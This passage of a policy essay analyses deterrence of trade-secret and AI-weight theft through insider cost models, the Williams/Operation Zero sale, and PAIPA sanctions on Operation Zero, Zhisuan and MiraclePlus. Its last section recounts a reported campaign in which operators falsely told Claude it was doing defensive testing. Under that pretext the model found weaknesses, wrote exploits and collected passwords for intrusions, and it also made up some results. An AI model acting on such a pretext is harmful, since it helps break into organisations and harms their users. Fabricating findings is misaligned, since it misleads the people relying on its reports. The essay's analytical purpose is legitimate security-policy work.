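Becker's model best fits **the insider who wants money**. If he is sure of success and has no expenses, he should refuse any offer below $2.05 million. Better monitoring and longer sentences raise that price, but even if he were certain to be caught and spend ten years in prison, he would lose the equivalent of only $13 million. Banerjee thought a state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model's weights, and a fifth of that would be enough to persuade him. Fear of punishment probably prevents many thefts of ordinary commercial secrets, for which such offers are rare. A developer can't assume that it will prevent theft of the best models' weights, and needs to arrange its systems so that no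 single employee can copy them.

**The insider who means to emigrate** only has to avoid being caught for a short time. After he leaves, r drops to about what it is for a sheltered criminal, and a ruined reputation in California hardly matters if his new employer knows where the files came from. Suppose that the company has a 0.2 chance of catching him before he leaves and a 0.4 chance of finding out afterwards, when exposure costs him $0.5 million and r is 0.05. His expected cost is then

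C = 0.9 × [0.2 × (3 + 0.8 × 1) + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.05 × 1)] = about $0.88 million.

If the company had a 0.5 chance of catching him before he left and a 0.1 chance afterwards, the cost would double to $1.76 million, even though the overall chance of detection would still be 0.6. For this insider, the speed of detection matters more than any sentence a judge could impose. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads, but nobody understood them until a stranger called attention to him, and he came within a day of flying home. When someone resigns or books a long trip abroad, companies could review that person's logs before they leave.

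**The insider who leaks on principle** may welcome being named, like the activists who would release a model for free, or he may think the model is too dangerous for one company to control. If he has already decided to leave the industry and values the admiration he expects at $1.5 million, E is −1.5. With one year in prison, his expected cost is 0.54 × (−1.5 + 0.8), or −$0.38 million. He would expect to gain from being caught, so better detection would encourage him. A long sentence could still deter him, since ten years would raise his expected cost to $3.5 million, unless the harsher sentence also won him more admiration.

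He also has some legal protection. The federal theft statute requires that the thief intend an economic benefit for somebody other than the owner, and a lawyer could argue that someone giving a model away for free has no such intent. Prosecutors would answer that everyone who downloads it benefits. Federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This gives an employee worried about danger a way to act without publishing anything. It doesn't help someone who wants to give everyone the weights, and the only way to stop that person is to deny them access.

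**The insider whom a foreign service coerces** may not want to steal at all. Suppose that it threatens his parents, who live in the country it works for. If K is what he expects to lose by refusing, he goes ahead if

p × G + K > B + C.

With K worth $5 million to him, he will steal without being paid, despite an expected cost of $2.05 million. Raising C would help only if it exceeded K, and few people would let their parents suffer to avoid prison themselves. American courts accept duress as a defence, but usually only when the threat is immediate and the defendant had no reasonable way to escape it, so a warning about relatives abroad often won't qualify.

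Harsh punishment can make his position worse, because once he has handed over one file, the service can threaten to expose him. In the example, exposure would cost him $3 million in lost career plus $0.8 million in expected prison, so K rises by $3.8 million. Each extra year in prison would strengthen the service's hold over him. A promise of leniency for people who come forward early would weaken it. Helping his relatives to leave would also weaken it, and the government can sometimes do this, though his employer usually cannot. He also needs to believe that he won't lose his job or his visa for reporting the threat. If a company suspends everyone who admits to such contact, very few people will report it.

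## Thefts that join several kinds of attacker

An engineer who steals because a foreign intelligence service threatens his parents takes nearly all the risk of a theft that benefits somebody else. Many paid thieves are in much the same position. Whoever wants the secret may live where foreign courts can't reach him, while the person who copies the files works under his own name in the victim's country.

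These joint thefts also make punishments easier to compare. The secret and the victim are the same for everyone involved, so differences in punishment come mostly from their roles and where they live. Ding's year in prison is hard to compare with a Russian hacker's freedom because they stole different things from different victims.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams, an Australian, was an executive at Trenchant, the cyber division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). Between April 2022 and August 2025, he stole eight components of hacking tools that his employer sold only to the US government and selected allies. He sold the components to the Russian broker Operation Zero.

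Williams signed contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, which provided for an initial payment and further payments for technical support. He received $1.3 million. He kept selling after the FBI interviewed him about the theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He also has to give up $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. The prosecutors' office says the judge ordered another $1.3 million in restitution, but the U.S. Department of Justice said in a release that day that she set a restitution hearing for May. Williams admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times what he was paid. Under the sentencing guidelines,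 a loss of that size points to 78 to 97 months for a first offender. His term is in the middle of that range, although the judge probably weighed other factors too.

On the day of the sentencing, the State and Treasury Departments sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and Special Technology Services (STS), an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. Treasury also sanctioned several associates. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* mentions Zelenyuk's assistant, a second broker and a man suspected of links to the Trickbot cybercrime group.

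| Party | Part in the theft | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Williams | Stole and sold the tools | 87 months in prison; loss of his proceeds and house |
| Sergey Zelenyuk | Owned the broker | American assets frozen, no US visa; no arrest reported |
| Operation Zero and STS | Bought the tools or helped the business | American assets frozen, cut off from American banks and investors |
| Eventual buyers | Received the tools | None made public |

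Treasury said Operation Zero resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the alleged buyers included foreign customers. No American agency appears to have named any of the buyers or announced a penalty against one.

The buyers may still have lost money. If the US government warned software makers about the flaws that the tools exploited, the makers could repair them and the buyers would have paid for useless code. But that loss would be an expense of the operation rather than a penalty for being caught. And if one of the buyers was a Russian intelligence agency, it was already under American sanctions and had little to fear from more.

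### How PAIPA works

The State Department's part of the February action was the first use of PAIPA, the 2022 law on trade-secret theft. The theft has to be significant and has to harm an American owner. It must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to cause one. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the law covers four groups of foreigners:

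- those who knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it
- those who gave it significant financial, material or technological support
- companies that such people own or control, or that act for them
- chief executives and board members of the foreign companies involved

The first two groups matter most for joint thefts, because a principal can belong to either without accessing the victim's network. Foley & Lardner point out that the method of theft doesn't matter either. A foreign company could face sanctions if an engineer it hired brought his old employer's files with him.

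The President must impose at least five of twelve penalties on a company. The twelve include freezing its property, putting it on the Entity List, excluding it from government contracts, banning American investment in it and keeping its officers out of the country. For an individual, the law requires an asset freeze and a visa ban.

The minimum of five penalties is less harsh than it sounds. Operation Zero and STS received an asset freeze, a $10 million limit on American loans, and bans on foreign exchange, banking transactions and American investment. The asset freeze already forbids nearly all dealings with a company except importing its goods, so the other four penalties add little. The five did not include placement on the Entity List, which is probably the penalty that an AI developer short of chips would fear most.

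Under PAIPA, the government can sanction an offender without finding or arresting them, delivering court papers or convincing a jury. It publishes a name, and American banks and companies then have to refuse business with that party or risk penalties themselves. The loss depends on how much the offender needs those banks and companies. A broker that pays in cryptocurrency and sells to the Russian government may not lose much. But King & Spalding note the State Department's view that Zelenyuk founded STS partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts, which suggests that such restrictions were at least a nuisance.

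The listing also makes the next theft riskier for the agent. An American engineer who sells files to Operation Zero now violates sanctions as well as trade-secret law, and prosecutors can prove the sanctions violation without showing that the files were a trade secret.

PAIPA requires the President to punish anyone who qualifies, but the President also decides who qualifies. No one did until the law had been in force for more than three years. The requirement therefore may not answer the complaint that Washington threatens sanctions but rarely imposes them.

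### The sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026 the State Department used PAIPA a second time, and for the first time against Chinese companies. It sanctioned Zhisuan, the company that Ding had founded while he worked at Google, and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm. MiraclePlus grew out of the Chinese programme of Y Combinator, the Californian start-up investor, and its founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the grounds for each:

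| Entity | State Department's ground |
|---|---|
| Zhisuan | Knowingly took part in significant trade-secret theft or benefited from it |
| MiraclePlus's management company | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
| Two MiraclePlus investment funds | MiraclePlus manages them |
| A further MiraclePlus company | One of the two funds owns it |

The State Department said that Ding had applied to MiraclePlus's start-up programme, advertised his knowledge of Google's systems and claimed that he could replicate them in China. MiraclePlus then gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

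MiraclePlus denies ever investing. In a statement on 20 October, it also said that the US government had not warned it and that the company was trying to get the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

The records conflict on whether MiraclePlus invested in Zhisuan. Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes an investment agreement in the American court file dated 20 November 2023. Under it, one of the MiraclePlus funds was to pay 5.026 million yuan, about $700,000 at the time, for 7 per cent of Zhisuan. But the Chinese company register has never listed any shareholder other than Ding. Huxiu suggests that MiraclePlus may have signed the agreement and never completed the investment. That would reconcile the two records, but neither shows whether any money was paid.

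Huxiu also objects that PAIPA punishes support for a theft, not investment in a thief's company. Ding had been uploading Google's files since May 2022, so money promised in November 2023 could hardly have helped him do it. The State Department could reply that Ding committed a further theft that December, when he downloaded the files to his own computer after signing the agreement, but it does not appear to have made that argument.

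Showing that it knew nothing about the theft would not necessarily help MiraclePlus. Huxiu points out that the clause on supporters omits the word "knowingly". A penalty for unknowing support cannot deter investors from backing a theft they don't know about, but it can make them ask more questions. Suppose an investor expects one founder in 500 to bring it sanctions costing $20 million. That adds $40,000 to the expected cost of each investment, which would pay for a decent background check. Ding might still have passed one, since prosecutors said he had prepared a false reference for a start-up programme that appears to have been MiraclePlus's. Even so, when a former Google engineer promises to replicate Google's platform, investors have an obvious reason to ask how he would do it.

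The evidence also doesn't support calling MiraclePlus a principal. No court has found that it or anyone else asked Ding to steal, and he founded Zhisuan himself. If MiraclePlus did invest, it was a late financial backer.

The sanctions may cost MiraclePlus more in lost business than in frozen property. The funds on the list invest in yuan and probably hold most of their assets in China, and Huxiu notes that MiraclePlus's dollar fund is not on it. American investors, banks and partners may avoid the firm anyway, since few will want to work out which entities are safe to deal with. The authorities allowed some transactions to wind up existing business until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The sanctions will not automatically end if Ding wins his appeal, because PAIPA doesn't require a conviction.

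ABC News reported that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". On 26 October the ministry published draft rules for punishing foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets in ways that threaten China's sovereignty, security or development. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) says the ministry could ban offenders from investing in or trading with China and bar their staff from entering the country. The National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* describes the draft as a "sanctions-style mechanism" with limited procedural protections. MiraclePlus could also object to PAIPA on those grounds.

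The draft came exactly a week after the sanctions, but it probably wasn't written in retaliation. Rules of this kind usually take longer than a week to write, and Steptoe describes several other steps that Beijing took during the year to keep technology in the country. The draft was open for comment until 24 November, and no final version appears to have come out since. If the ministry adopts it, an American government that wants to use PAIPA again will have to take into account that China has a response ready.

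### The displacement argument

Sanctions on brokers and investors are an attempt to punish somebody other than the person who copied the files. Punishing only that person may achieve little, for reasons that can be set out in four steps:

1. A principal can choose who steals for it.
2. It will choose agents whose punishment costs it least.
3. It therefore feels penalties on agents only as a higher price for their services.
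4. If the stolen asset is valuable enough, it can pay that price.

If all four hold, harsher punishment of agents changes who steals and what they charge, but does not stop the theft. This is displacement applied to people instead of methods. Put formally, an agent with an expected cost of C_A will not work for a fee below C_A. If the principal pays just enough, and its own expected cost is C_P, it goes ahead if

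p × G > B + C_A + C_P,

where B now stands for its expenses apart from the fee. A state's C_P may be close to zero, and then the agent's risk is the only part of the right-hand side that punishment can change.

In the earlier example, the insider who wanted money had an expected cost of $2.05 million. If he has a 50 per cent chance of success and the principal has no other costs, hiring him pays when the secret is worth more than $4.1 million. If he faced ten years in prison instead of one, his expected cost would be $5.94 million, and the secret would have to be worth more than $11.9 million. The longer sentence would prevent thefts of secrets worth between those two amounts, but not the theft of model weights worth $100 million to a state. All of these values are invented, but they show that the fourth step holds for frontier models but not for many ordinary trade secrets.

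The second step holds when agents are equally able. Given two engineers with the same access, the principal should prefer the one who is about to emigrate. But a principal wants the largest profit, and the agent with the least to fear may also be the least likely to succeed. A hacker in a safe haven might steal for a much smaller fee than the insider. If he had only a 5 per cent chance of getting the weights and needed $1 million for equipment, however, the principal could expect to make less than $4 million by hiring him, compared with almost $48 million by hiring the insider. It would choose the insider, even though it would have to pay more to make up for the punishment the insider risks.

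### When agents refuse, talk or get caught

Penalties on agents might still protect secrets if they made agents too expensive or too hard to find. The Williams case suggests that penalties may not raise the price enough, because an agent who underestimates the danger will accept too little for the risk. Under the losses and chance of prison assumed earlier for the insider, a man who expected 87 months would find the $1.3 million that Williams received worthwhile only if he thought his chance of being identified was below about 15 per cent. For the full $4 million, it would have to be below about 45 per cent. Williams carried on after talking to the FBI, when a cautious person would have put the chance much higher.

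Secrets may be safer when employees refuse to sell them at all than when they demand a high price, at least in companies that give few people access. Suppose ten employees can copy the weights and each has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a generous offer. The chance that at least one accepts is 40 per cent. If heavier penalties halved each employee's chance of accepting, that figure would fall to 22 per cent. With a thousand such employees, someone would almost certainly accept in either case, so punishment works better when combined with limits on access.

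A captured agent can also give evidence against the principal. Williams pleaded guilty four months before the sanctions on Operation Zero, and the government probably used what he admitted, although it has not said so. Such evidence makes it easier to attribute the theft to the principal. A company with American customers could then face prosecution and a lawsuit, while a ministry could expect to be publicly named again.

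A broker also limits what the agent can reveal. Williams could describe his contracts with Operation Zero, but nothing made public suggests that he knew who would end up with the tools. If he didn't know, his full cooperation could lead investigators only as far as the broker in St Petersburg. A principal with a lot to lose might hire a broker for this reason alone.

Each extra person involved in a theft might talk or make a mistake. If each helper has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving the theft away, an organiser with four helpers faces a 19 per cent chance of discovery, compared with 5 per cent with one. Governments can try to raise that chance by paying for information. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* mentions a reward of up to $10 million for identifying or locating people who hack American critical infrastructure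 on a foreign government's orders. It is unclear whether a theft from an AI developer would qualify.

The supposed buyer may also be an undercover agent. Gregory Justice, who worked for an American defence contractor, sold satellite secrets to a man he believed was a Russian intelligence officer. The man was working undercover for the FBI, and Justice was sentenced to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California's *Engineer at Defense Contractor who Sold Satellite Secrets*. An insider who knows of such cases has to worry that any stranger offering money works for the police. Operation Zero avoided this problem by advertising openly, which let sellers check that they were dealing with the real company, but the publicity also made it an easy target for sanctions.

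These objections weaken the displacement argument most when the principal has assets or customers that the United States can reach, because it can then lose far more than the fee if an agent testifies. They weaken it least when a state wants a frontier model, has months to find a willing person and can tolerate being named.

### The contractor with two jobs

It isn't always clear who a hacker is working for, because some contractors hack for a government and also steal on their own account. Zhou Shuai founded the cybersecurity company Shanghai Heiying in 2010 and still owns most of it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says the company has employed numerous hackers backed by China, including Yin Kecheng. In 2025, American prosecutors accused both men of hacking for profit.

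In 2019 FireEye described APT41, a Chinese group that spied for the state and also robbed video-game companies, often late at night. American prosecutors alleged in 2020 that one alleged member had told an associate that his connection to the Ministry of State Security would protect him unless something very big happened. The five accused Chinese hackers remained at large. The two people arrested were Malaysian businessmen accused of helping to make money from the gaming thefts.

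The following is inference, but it fits that case. A state that tolerates its contractors' private crimes can hire them for less, because they also get protection. But those crimes depend on customers, payments and partners abroad, some of which police can reach more easily than the contractors themselves. The private crimes can therefore lead police to people who also know about the contractors' work for the state.

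Stolen weights would strain the arrangement more than stolen gaming currency does. A contractor who stole a model for a ministry could keep a copy and sell it to someone else. The ministry would lose its exclusive advantage and might be blamed for the sale, so it would have a strong reason to punish him, and his own government may be the one most likely to imprison him.

When a thief works both for a state ministry and for himself, foreign investigators might not be able to tell which of the two he stole a particular file for. Their governments can often punish him without knowing, since a charge of trade-secret theft or a sanction can apply in either case. The distinction matters more if prosecutors want to charge him with economic espionage, or if a government wants to retaliate against his state.

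### An intrusion with few people to arrest

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which AI did most of the work. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

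The operators chose the targets and built a system that split each attack into small tasks. They told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also made up some results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check what it found. This problem has probably shrunk as models have improved. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details they needed to verify its account.

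An AI agent fits the second step of the displacement argument almost perfectly. It cannot be jailed or arrested on a trip abroad, and it needs no extra pay when the risk rises. The operators are still guilty of the intrusion, but there may be fewer of them. If AI reduced a team of ten contractors to two, and investigators identified everyone, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 94 to 44 per cent, using the 25 per cent chance of arrest abroad assumed earlier for a contractor. For officers with only a 2 per cent chance each, it would fall from 18 to 4 per cent. There would also be fewer people who might accept a reward for talking.

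But GTG-1002 left a written record in place of human witnesses. It had to send its instructions to Anthropic, an American company, which could read them, close the accounts, warn the victims and inform the authorities. No arrests appear to have followed. A state that ran a freely available model on its own computers would not leave such a record with anyone outside its control, and the few people supervising the model would never need to leave the country.
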